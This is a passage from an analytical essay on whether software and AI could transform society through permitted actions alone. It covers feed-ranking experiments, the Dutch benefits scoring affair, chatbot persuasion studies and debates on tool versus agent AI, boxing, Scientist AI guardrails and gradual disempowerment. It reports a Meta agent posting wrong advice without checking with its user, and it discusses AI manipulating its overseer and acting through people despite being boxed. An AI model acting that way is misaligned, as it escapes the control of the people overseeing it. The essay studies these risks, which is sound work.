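| Called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Took an unfavourable view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All of the results in the first column, and none in the second, are statistically significant. The last row suggests why. The algorithm showed people posts by conservative activists, some people followed those activists, and people keep seeing posts from accounts they follow after the algorithm is turned off. If this is right, the 2020 studies may have found nothing because they tested only the second column.

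The first column is based on about 1,200 people, all of whom had actively chosen a chronological feed and may react differently from everyone else. The algorithm also did not change which party people supported or how much they disliked the other one. It changed their views on current news, which are easier to change.

Nobody outside the company can say for certain whether this was an accident. Elon Musk had owned the platform since late 2022, and he later endorsed Trump. But Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier work which found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), which compared real users' feeds after Musk's purchase, suggests that the software may not have favoured right-leaning accounts because of their politics. They may have gained reach because they posted more agitating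 material, which would make the tilt a by-product of seeking clicks, or because Musk paid attention to them, which would have more to do with his habits than with the software.

### Two degrees

Other researchers have changed feeds without a platform's help, using browser extensions that rearrange posts before the user sees them. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) describes a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of X. A language model picked out posts that expressed contempt for the other party or for democratic rules. After three days without changes, the extension pushed these posts down for some users and added more of them for others.

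Afterwards the users rated their feelings about the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare each change to about three years of the trend in Americans' feelings about the other party. The margins of error are wide, so the real effects could be close to zero or about twice as large. The extension added about 11 hostile posts per person per day for the colder group, far fewer than the roughly 85 it pushed down for the warmer group. Three quarters of the participants noticed no change in their experience of X.

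A longer experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), tested five alternative rankings with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time, for up to six months around the 2024 election. One ranking favoured posts both parties would find valuable, and another added news from reliable sources. Taken together, the five rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other by 1.5 degrees. On the researchers' main index, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. The rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other side or support for political violence, and people reported slightly worse experiences online.

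The new rankings reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Reddit but increased the time they spent on X by about 20 seconds a day. If that is right, X's usual ranking didn't maximize the time people spent there, which fits X promoting hostility by accident better than it fits a plan to profit from it.

The effects in all these experiments are small, and it is tempting to conclude that feeds don't matter much. But the experiments have a shared limitation. Write *Y*(*own*, *others*) for a person's attitude when she has one kind of feed and everybody else has another. An experiment on a few thousand people measures

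*Y*(new, old) − *Y*(old, old)

while the effect of changing a whole platform is

*Y*(new, new) − *Y*(old, old)

Changing some people's feeds can have a very different effect from changing everyone's. If a ranking rewards insults, politicians and journalists may learn to write insults, and people with a different feed will read them too, or hear them on television. An experiment that compares the two groups then finds little difference, because both live in the changed society. Similarly, someone who gave one household a car in 1900 and compared it with the neighbours would have learned very little about what cars do to a town.

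Stray and colleagues expect their rankings would bring greater benefits if a whole platform adopted them, partly because creators would change what they post, and partly because the extension couldn't change what people saw on their phones. This is plausible but untested, and creators who lost their audience on one platform might equally post their insults on another.

### Scoring

A score can do more harm than a ranking because an official may act on it. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, tens of thousands of families fell into debt after the tax administration wrongly treated them as fraudsters or punished them severely for small mistakes.

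The Netherlands pays parents an advance towards the cost of childcare and checks afterwards whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 the tax administration used a model trained on past cases to score applications for risk, and officials examined the applications with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials were not told why a score was high.

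Officials stopped payments and demanded money back, which the model couldn't do. If a parent couldn't prove she had paid her full share of the year's childcare costs, the administration reclaimed the entire year's benefit, even if the missing amount was small. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros as a result.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority reported in July 2020 that the model had used an applicant's lack of Dutch citizenship as a sign of risk, which it judged unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that the administration had unnecessarily kept records of the second nationalities of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens, and that officials had used nationality when looking for organised fraud, a practice that didn't require a model.

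In its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), a parliamentary committee spread the blame much more widely. It found that the affair had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it criticised ministers, tax officials, the administrative courts, and parliament itself, which had passed a law with too little room for hard cases. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021.

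One way to separate the software's share is to break the harm into parts:

total reclaimed = applications examined × share found at fault × average sum reclaimed

The model mainly affected the first part, by choosing whose applications officials would examine. Suppose they examine 1,000 applications and find a small mistake in 200 of them. If they reclaim only the €200 that each family wrongly received, the total is €40,000. If they reclaim a whole year's benefit of €20,000 from each, it is €4 million. The model's output is the same in both cases, so the hundredfold difference comes from the law and the people who interpret it.

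Two episodes support this division. In 2014 officials stopped the benefits of about 300 families because they suspected the families' childminding agency. A fraud team had picked out the agency, so the families' risk scores didn't matter. In October 2019 the Council of State, which had upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years, decided that the law allowed the administration to reclaim a proportionate sum. This removed much of the cruelty without any change to the software.

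The model still contributed to the harm by putting foreign citizens at the front of the queue for ruinous treatment, without exceeding any permission that a computer enforced. Officials who received a high score without reasons may also have been more willing to suspect the family, though it is hard to prove how often this happened.

Whether the affair was an accident depends on the period. Presumably nobody set out to bankrupt innocent parents. But in 2017 a legal adviser inside the administration warned that it had treated the families in the agency case wrongly and should compensate them, and her superiors did not follow the advice. The harm after her warning looks more like negligence. The affair also bears on Mueller's point that people can correct a machine that goes wrong. People could have corrected this one at any time, but for years those with the power to do so thought, or preferred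 to think, that it was working.

### Answering

A chatbot has the widest interface of the three kinds of system, since it can write anything to anyone who asks. Researchers have tested how well its answers can persuade people, mostly by instructing it to be persuasive.

Before the 2024 US presidential election, a team that included David Rand had chatbots argue politely for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in conversations with 2,306 Americans (Nature Asia). Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the conversations moved support for a candidate by 2 or 3 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. They estimate that political advertising, by comparison, shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. Science in Poland reports that the effects were about three times larger in Canada and Poland before their 2025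 elections, and that the effect in Poland fell by 78 per cent when the chatbot couldn't cite facts.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger set of experiments, which covered political issues instead of candidates. In them, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 issues, for nine minutes on average. Models told only to be persuasive moved people's views by 8.3 points, and models told to pack in facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Among people who had talked to GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained after a month.

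In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether any human could be as persuasive as AI. They had AI systems compete against several groups of people to persuade by text message, and offered the best human persuaders in most groups bonuses of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | How far they moved people, in points | AI's lead over them |
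|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions, and they had chosen the issues themselves. They wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half, while the AI wrote about 294 almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Its advantage apparently came from how much information it could supply, not from deep insight into people. An engineer could therefore limit that advantage by capping the length of replies, but the cap would also shorten every useful answer.

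Chatbots can change what people do as well as what they think. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, recruited 14,779 British adults and had chatbots ask them to sign real petitions on issues such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The chatbots changed opinions mainly among people who had disagreed, but got signatures mainly from people who already agreed and hadn't acted. Getting supporters to act may matter more for politics than changing opinions, but signing a petition takes little effort, and nobody knows whether the result would hold for a strike or a riot.

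The participants in these studies had also agreed to talk to a chatbot, usually for money. People at home can close the window, and getting them to engage at all may be the main obstacle, according to the petition study. They can also learn to be wary. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short warning before the conversation made people harder to persuade. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a chatbot seemed less persuasive to people who had reason to think it was biased.

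The bigger limitation for this dispute is that the chatbots were told to persuade. The experiments measure what somebody could do deliberately with a permitted chatbot, which is a rough guide to how far an accidental bias could go but no evidence that one exists. One finding does come close to an accident: the election chatbots were told to stick to the facts, yet in every country tested, those arguing for right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. Nobody had asked for that difference, and no permission gate would have blocked it. Vargiu and Nai suggest that persuasion by AI can exploit imbalances in what the models "know".

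### The wrong answer at Meta

An answer can do damage if somebody trusts it, even if it is neither political nor persuasive. In March 2026 an engineer at Meta caused a security incident by following an AI agent's advice. According to the technology news site The Information, the engineer had asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague used an agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer to the forum without checking with the colleague first. The answer was wrong, and by acting on it the engineer made a large amount of company and user data visible for about two hours to engineers who had no permission to see it.

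This was an accident. The agent needed only the ability to post on a forum. The employee had the power to change who could see the data, and used it in good faith. To prevent the accident, a gate on the agent's tool calls would have had to determine whether a piece of technical advice was correct, which is much harder than determining whether an agent may delete a database. A check on the employee's change, such as a second engineer's approval, would have been more likely to prevent it, because the danger was visible in the settings by then.

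### A small push on a billion people

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If ChatGPT's answers led one in a thousand of them to do something they wouldn't otherwise have done, that would be 1.2 million people. Much of the worry about chatbots rests on this kind of multiplication, which doesn't account for the direction in which the answers influence people.

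Suppose that a model's answers push each of *N* people by the same small amount, a share *q* of them one way on some issue and the rest the other way. The net number pushed is

*N*(2*q* − 1)

If a million people each get an equal push in one of two directions at random, the pushes nearly cancel, typically leaving a net of about 1,000 in one direction. If 51 per cent are pushed the same way, the net is 20,000, and if everyone is, it is a million. A single model may bring the same bias to every conversation, much as CrowdStrike sent the same fault to millions of computers, but a biased answer doesn't cause a visible crash.

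Elections can make something large and lasting out of a small net push. If a share *s* of voters consult a chatbot about an election, and a net share *d* of those switch from one of the two leading candidates to the other, the gap between the candidates changes by

2*sd*

because each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. If a fifth of voters consult one and it switches one in a hundred of them, the gap changes by 0.4 percentage points. That would make no difference to most elections, but it would decide a very close one, and the winner would govern for years after the voters had forgotten the conversation.

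Several things work against this. Rival campaigns can use chatbots too, and then only the difference between them counts. Voters may use models from different companies with different biases. And opinions fade. If about 40 per cent of a shift survives each month, and a person has an equally effective conversation every month, the total just after the latest one approaches

*d* + 0.4*d* + 0.16*d* + … = *d* / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.7*d*

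where *d* is now the shift from a single conversation. A 10-point shift would therefore level off at about 17 points, however many years the conversations went on. This is only a sketch, since the experiments measured one month and nobody has shown that later conversations work as well as the first.

Some effects may last because the person does something that keeps them going. The X users who followed activists' accounts had arranged to see more of the same kind of posts every day. Somebody who joins a party, leaves a job or stops reading newspapers on a chatbot's advice has done something similar. A follow-up survey of opinions could easily miss these actions.

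### Did any of it amount to a revolution?

The Dutch affair comes closest to a social revolution because it brought down a government, but its effects were not large and lasting enough to count as one, even in the looser sense. It changed little about who governed, since Rutte's party came first again in the election two months later and he led the next cabinet. The affair did enormous damage to the families, but most Dutch people went on living, working and voting much as before.

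The chatbot experiments don't qualify either, and they weren't accidents. The incident at Meta was an accident and nothing like a revolution.

Social media may have transformed society, if we count the platforms themselves and not just how they rank posts. They have changed how a large part of the world gets its news and spends its evenings. Gauthier and colleagues point to a 2018 experiment in which people who gave up Facebook altogether became less politically polarised, whereas switching off only the ranking had no measurable effect. A 2020 experiment in which people also gave up Facebook found a possible effect on votes for Trump, but the result did not meet the researchers' own standard of proof.

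Companies deliberately built the platforms to spread, and billions of people signed up. The accident, if there was one, would be damage to politics or to people's lives that nobody intended and that wouldn't have happened without the platforms. The experiments neither establish nor rule out such society-wide damage, because they couldn't compare the United States with a version of it without Facebook.

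## Could far more capable systems transform society through permitted actions alone?

No software accident has come close to causing a social revolution, so people who expect far more capable AI to cause one have to argue from how such systems would work and how people would use them. One argument concerns a system that can only give advice. Another concerns many separate, authorised uses of AI whose effects add up.

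### A system that only advises

The argument about advice goes roughly like this:

1. People will build AI far more capable than they are, because they want it to change the world, for instance by curing diseases.
2. If the AI can only give advice, it will change the world through the people who follow that advice.
3. Much of the most valuable advice will be advice that those people can't check.
4. Following advice they can't check can have enormous effects that nobody intended.
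5. So AI could transform a society by accident even if its only permission is to answer questions.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought that an advisory system would be much safer than this suggests. His 2012 essay prompted the Yudkowsky article whose commenters debated hardwiring. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his example of Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the driver the best one. If she doesn't like it, she can change the settings and look at another. He called such a program a tool, and thought it differed from an agent only in its last step, where it shows the result instead of acting on it.

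| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Work out which action scores best, given a fixed set of data | Work out which action scores best, given a fixed set of data |
| Step 2 | Explain the action and its likely results to the user | Carry out the action |

Programmers can usually separate choosing an action from carrying it out, so Karnofsky expected that they could build very capable AI and leave out the instruction to act. Such a tool might misread a question and rank the wrong answer first, but it would have no goal of its own and so no reason to trick anybody.

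Karnofsky answered the usual objections. If a tool needed more data, it could report what to collect and why, and people could decide whether to collect it. If people used it to improve itself, the process could stop after a set number of rounds and produce a better tool. Somebody in a hurry for power might launch an agent anyway, but he thought this called for security measures against reckless people more than for theories about how to build friendly agents.

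Like Samuel and Mueller, Karnofsky relied heavily on the machine's lack of motives, which makes trickery unlikely but doesn't rule out accidents. Even a navigation app can cause one. Suppose 4,000 drivers go from a suburb to the city centre every morning. They have two routes, each made up of a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes *n*/100 minutes when *n* drivers use it. One route starts with its narrow road and the other ends with it. The drivers split evenly, and each trip takes

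2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes

Then an app discovers a lane that connects the two narrow roads and takes almost no time to drive. Each driver can now save time by using both narrow roads, so they all do, and each trip takes

4,000/100 + 4,000/100 = 80 minutes

No driver can do better alone, because going back to a wide road would lengthen her trip to 85 minutes. This effect is called Braess's paradox. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* notes that people regularly accuse navigation apps of causing it, especially in Los Angeles, and describes the drivers as the tool's "appendages". The app gave each driver the best advice available and had no permission to steer the cars.

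### Explaining things to the user

In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky argued that the step in which the tool explains its plan is harder than it sounds. A programmer has to turn "explain this to the user" into something a computer can calculate. One way is to have the program predict what the user would believe after each possible explanation *e*, and pick the *e* that maximises

match(user's beliefs after *e*, reality)

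A program that does this is already choosing its words for their effect on somebody's mind. The obvious alternative ways to score explanations are worse. Scoring them by how well things turn out may favor a false explanation, since a false belief sometimes leads people to do the right thing, and scoring them by how happy the user ends up may lead the program to recommend drugs.

Yudkowsky also doubted that people could check the answers. A chess computer's full reason for a move may be a tree of billions of possible continuations. If an AI proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to work out whether the protein will fold as the AI predicts. Requiring explanations that people understand would bring back the problem of how to score an explanation.

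But people can test a good deal of advice without understanding it. A laboratory can make the protein and test it, and a drug trial works the same way whether a chemist or a computer proposed the drug. Some answers are even easier to check. It takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone given 83 and 97 can multiply them on paper. The third premise is therefore strongest for advice that people can neither verify nor try out on a small scale, such as a plan to replace a country's currency.

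Correct advice can also transform a society. A treatment that safely let most people live to 120 would pass its trials, but it would also ruin many pension funds.

### Safe but useless

The website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a page called *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* It argues that if people buried an AI's computers in concrete and never went near them, the AI would be "safe, but useless", and that to get a miraculous technology out of it, they would have to let it affect the world somehow.

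Suppose an AI is allowed to talk only to a woman named Alice. If she is going to use its help to build things that no human could have designed, she will have to do many things she doesn't fully understand. The AI can then act in the physical world through her. Yudkowsky thinks a clever enough AI could also manipulate her, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

This is right about authority, which always includes what a program's users do with its output. But the site also concludes that people lose the safety as soon as they use the AI, which would follow only if safety were all or nothing. Alice could accept only answers that somebody can check, or build each device in a remote laboratory first. She would get less from the AI but also take less risk. Whether any such compromise is good enough depends on how much people want the answers they can't check. The site predicts that they will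 want them very much, and says that AI companies have in any case stopped trying to box their systems and are connecting them to the internet.

### Why tools become agents

Gwern argues against relying on tools on both economic and technical grounds. The economic argument is that a person who approves each step eventually becomes the slowest part of the process. Suppose the café's assistant takes nine minutes to prepare an order and the manager takes one minute to check it. Without her check, the café could send 11 per cent more orders, which is hardly worth the risk. Now suppose a better model prepares an order in 5.4 seconds. Her check would then take up 92 per cent of the total time, and dropping it would make the process twelve times as fast. A trading firm might benefit from that speedup, even though a café has no use for so many orders.

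People may also stop adding anything useful to the software's work. Gwern gives the example of "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, more and more games were decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

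A system learns faster if it can act. Suppose a program has to find the lowest setting at which an oven burns croissants, on a dial with 1,000 steps. If somebody bakes croissants at random settings and sends it the results, it will need roughly a thousand results to find the exact step. If it can choose the settings, it can start in the middle, halve the range each time, and find the step in about ten tests.

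This is a stronger reason to let AI choose its own experiments than to let it run a bakery. Many of the actions Gwern lists are choices about what to read or calculate next, and Karnofsky had allowed for a fixed set of safe ways to gather data. Gwern also argues that an agent can always match a tool, because it can choose to only talk. That argument compares how well each performs, but not how much harm their mistakes do.

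According to *Tools want to become agents*, if someone asks a very capable tool for the best plan to achieve a goal, the plan may well be to use the tool as an agent, because the tool is the most capable resource its owner has.

Gwern's forecast that people would build agents has come true. In a 2023 discussion, *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, one participant already thought the forecast was proving more accurate, because people were turning text generators into agents as fast as they could. Since then, companies have built agents that write code, handle email and buy things. Programmers who use Anthropic's auto mode no longer approve most of their agents' actions themselves. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the same commercial reason as Gwern, that users want agents.

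Karnofsky was right about the narrower claim that a system with very general abilities could work as a tool, as early chatbots showed. Another participant in the 2023 discussion pointed out that these chatbots also interpreted requests with a good deal of common sense, unlike the machines in earlier thought experiments that flooded a room when told to fill a cauldron. But people might not stick to using AI as a tool, even if it was safer.

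### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and his colleagues want companies to go back to building AI that is more like a tool. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they propose a "Scientist AI" designed from the start to have no goals in the world. It would form theories to explain data and use them to answer questions, while keeping track of its uncertainty. Researchers could use it to speed up science, including research on AI safety.

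A Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for other people's agents. Before the café's assistant sent a message, for instance, the Scientist AI might estimate the chance that the message would do serious harm, and block it if the chance was too high. This would be a permission gate that assesses actions much more accurately. It would probably catch the message to nine hundred customers. It would be less useful against harm that builds up from millions of messages, because the chance that any one of them does serious harm is close to zero.

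Scientist AI is a better answer to Yudkowsky than Google Maps was, because Bengio and colleagues take the danger of hidden goals seriously and design against it. It doesn't answer the argument about Alice, who could still follow honest advice and bring about something nobody foresaw. It also has to compete with agents that do the work themselves. Bengio and colleagues allow for this by assuming that people may build agents despite the risks.

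### Does planning ahead pay?

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman accept that AI will surpass people at many tasks but doubt that it will gain much from long-range planning. They distinguish short-term goals, such as designing a bridge that somebody can evaluate on its own merits, from long-term goals, such as setting a company's strategy for the next decade. They argue that real societies are close to chaotic, so beyond some point extra intelligence hardly improves a forecast.

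A simple model shows why. Suppose the error in a forecast starts at ε and doubles every *d* days, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches *L*. It then lasts for

*T* = *d* × log₂(*L*/ε) days

If the error doubles every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only about 20 days.

Barak and Edelman also cite data on Swedish men. Doctors averaged 7.4 on the army's test of cognitive ability, while chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7 and earned three times as much. Apparently something other than intelligence helps people reach top positions. This is weak evidence about machines far outside the human range, but it counts against the idea that the cleverest party always ends up in charge.

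They conclude that the contest to worry about is between an AI with long-term plans and people who have their own AI engineers and advisers, rather than people alone, and they don't expect the AI to have an overwhelming advantage. They wrote in the days of GPT-3, when training by trial and error had achieved little outside games. Companies have since used it widely to train agents for longer tasks. They also doubted that intelligence helps much in persuading people, comparing it to a person trying to get a bone away from a dog. AI has since out-persuaded champion debaters, though mostly by supplying more information faster.

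If chaos limits how far ahead even very capable systems can predict, a planned takeover is less likely, but accidents may be more likely. A system that can't predict the effects of its advice ten years ahead can't warn anyone about them.

### How much rests on trust

The argument about advice depends most on the premise that people will follow advice they can't check. People already do this on a small scale. The engineer at Meta trusted a wrong answer, and most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command. But programmers who approve nearly every command still reject many of Claude's plans. To transform society this way, a great many people, or a few very powerful ones, would have to follow the same bad advice before anybody noticed the effects.

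Tighter permissions for the AI would change little here, since it is only permitted to answer. Limits on the people and organisations that use its answers could help more, such as a second engineer's approval at Meta or drug trials for a whole industry. Tighter permissions matter more once a tool has become an agent. Restricting what agents can reach, as Etzioni advises, keeps some of the tool's safety.

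### Many uses that add up

The other argument doesn't need an AI that is much cleverer than people, or anyone who follows bad advice. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their societies through a long series of sensible decisions to use AI. In outline:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they can't run without them.
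2. Firms, governments and individuals each have good reasons to use AI in place of people, and nothing forbids most of these uses.
3. As the uses add up, economies, cultures and states will need people less.
4. They will then serve people less well, and people will have less power to correct them.
5. So people could permanently lose control of their society without any program malfunctioning or exceeding its permissions.

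A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas all benefit from supplying it, and because she has money, usually from a job. In the United States, wages and other payments for work make up about 60 per cent of national income, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of the economy. If AI did most of the work, less of that income would go to workers, and firms would have less reason to make what workers want.

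The same reasoning applies to culture and government.

| | Why it serves people now | What AI could change | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Firms need workers, and workers spend their wages | AI does the work and makes more of the spending decisions | AI's share of national income |
| Culture | Ideas need people to spread them, and ideas that ruin their followers tend to die out | AI creates, selects and spreads ideas | How much popular content people still make |
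| State | Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials | AI profits pay the taxes, and AI does the policing and paperwork | How complicated laws become, and what AI does in courts and policing |

Kulveit and colleagues' best evidence about the state comes from countries that depend on oil revenue. A government funded by oil doesn't have to bargain with taxpayers, and it can buy the loyalty of the army and the rich. Soldiers and police can also refuse orders, which limits what a government can do to its people, but machines that did their jobs might not refuse.

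Fixing one of these systems can put more strain on another. If wages collapse, a government can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then depend for their income on a government that no longer relies on their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise as automation begins, then collapse before machines can do everything. People might therefore judge the change a success until it was too late to reverse it easily. Throughout, each AI system could be following its instructions correctly.

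Competition could drive the change even if nobody changed their mind. Suppose firms that let AI make their decisions grow faster than other firms by a fraction *g* each year. If they start with a share *s* of the market, then after *t* years the ratio of their share to everyone else's is

(*s* / (1 − *s*)) × (1 + *g*)ᵗ

Going from 10 to 90 per cent of the market takes about 90 years if *g* is 5 per cent, about 24 years if it is 20 per cent, and just over six years if they grow twice as fast as their rivals (*g* = 100 per cent). Institutions can adapt to a great deal in 90 years, but they would find it much harder to adapt in six.

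### Decisive and accumulative risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh gives a more general account in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). She distinguishes decisive risks, where catastrophe would come as a single sudden event such as an AI seizing power, from accumulative risks, where smaller harms build up until they pass a critical threshold. People usually treat these smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and lost jobs, as matters of ethics or social policy. They gradually weaken a society until a shock it would once have survived makes it collapse.

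Another philosopher, Vredenburgh, compares accumulative risk to a financial crisis. For decades banks kept less and less cash in reserve. Whenever one of them ran short, it borrowed from another, so its difficulty didn't lead to stricter rules. Then a shock hit all of them at once. She points out that an early accident might frighten people into regulating a decisive risk, but with an accumulative risk that accident may never happen. She recommends something like the stress tests that central banks now run to work out whether a bank would survive a sudden shock.

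Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in a collapse that everyone would notice, but Kulveit and colleagues' scenario could unfold without one. In its milder version, what people want has very little effect on what happens, even though they are richer than ever, the economy is growing, and elections still take place.

### Slow adoption and people who object

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute how fast any of this could happen. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and computers, which took decades to change how people worked because organisations had to restructure first. It also cites air traffic control, parts of which still use technology from the middle of the last century. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control by ordinary means, including the principle of least privilege, and they want institutions that can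 absorb shocks nobody predicted. The political scientist Henry Farrell summarises the debate in *Understanding AI as a social technology*.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that cars and social media changed societies in ways nobody could have predicted from the technology alone, and they don't claim that the effects of more capable systems will be small or foreseeable. They differ from Kulveit and colleagues mainly in expecting the change to be slow enough for people to adapt.

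The evidence on speed is mixed. ChatGPT reached 1.2 billion weekly users in under four years, far faster than electricity spread, but use by individuals is weak evidence of how quickly organisations such as government ministries would give up decisions. Auto mode is more relevant because it took decisions away from people, and it went from new to default in about eight months. However, this happened in programming, where the users are enthusiasts and can usually undo mistakes.

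Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes societies that slide towards disaster without resisting. The feedback loops in their accounts only make things worse, but historically people strike, vote, sue, boycott and riot, and some of that counteracts the harm. He cites the historian Roland, who compares a new weapon to an open door that people still have to decide to walk through.

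This criticism is fair to the way the scenarios are written, but a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that companies profiting from AI will use their money to influence politics and opinion, and that a country that holds back may lose ground to one that doesn't. They don't explain when resistance succeeds, though there are plenty of cases to learn from.

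Jedlička still sees a risk that people who expect AI to take over will cause an upheaval before it is able to. Similarly, a sound bank can fail if enough customers believe it is about to and withdraw their money. The software would then have transformed society without exceeding its permissions, and possibly without doing much at all.

### Would institutions still listen?

The argument depends most on the premise that institutions which need people less will serve them less and be harder to correct. Evidence from oil states mostly supports this, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Rich countries also spend a great deal on pensioners, who mostly don't work but do vote. This suggests that strong institutions can outlast the need for people that helped create them, at least for some decades. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that Norway still needs Norwegians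 to run its hospitals and police its streets, and that nobody has yet observed a state that doesn't need people for such work.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 can't settle this question, because no government yet gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI. The evidence shows people correcting software quickly when the harm is obvious, as Railway did after the PocketOS deletion. Railway's paying customers could see the problem, and the company needed to keep them. The argument concerns cases where the harm is hard to see and the people affected have less bargaining power.

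Tighter permissions for each program would barely change the conclusion, because even strict least privilege doesn't limit which tasks people hand over to software. An AI that runs a company's purchasing needs permission to choose suppliers and spend money. Thousands of purchasing staff can lose their jobs to such systems even if each system has only those permissions.

Limits on the tasks themselves would make more difference. Kulveit and colleagues discuss laws that would require people to oversee critical decisions or would stop AI from owning assets. They expect such limits to serve "mostly as stopgaps", because the more money a limit costs companies, the harder they will try to get round it. Firms in countries without the limit would also keep their growth advantage. A stopgap could still be valuable. In the simple model of competition, cutting that advantage from 20 to 5 per cent a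 year would give society 66 more years.

### Can deliberate choices make an accident?

It may seem odd to call gradual disempowerment an accident, because in that scenario people make deliberate decisions and get what they wanted. For example, a manager replaces her buyers with software, and a minister automates his tax office.

But an accident is harm that nobody intended, and people can intend each step without intending the combined result. The 4,000 drivers all chose to take the new lane, but they didn't intend the 80-minute trips that resulted. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents rather than one.

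Vredenburgh explains how careful people could exceed their own limit on risk. Suppose a government follows a precautionary rule and forbids any project with more than a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If each new use of AI independently adds a chance of 1 in 10,000, the rule will never forbid one. After 101 uses, the combined chance is over 1 per cent. The rule works only if the government applies it to all the uses together, which the rule doesn't require.

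Anyone who has read Kulveit and colleagues and replaces the buyers anyway has had some warning of what might follow. Strictly speaking, the result is still an accident, since foreseeing a harm isn't the same as intending it. But people would begin to call it negligence, as they did when Dutch officials ignored their own legal adviser.

Some of the choices would be deliberate. A ruler who automates the police so that no officer can refuse an order to fire on a crowd intends to make himself harder to remove. A company that lobbies against rules on AI intends to weaken them, though not to disempower humanity. The same was true of many choices in the revolutions Skocpol studied.

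People might also accept the result. If most of them understood the trade-off and preferred wealth and leisure to influence, the change would be neither an accident nor, in their own view, a harm. This defence works only if they could still reverse the change later, and Kulveit and colleagues' main fear is that they couldn't.
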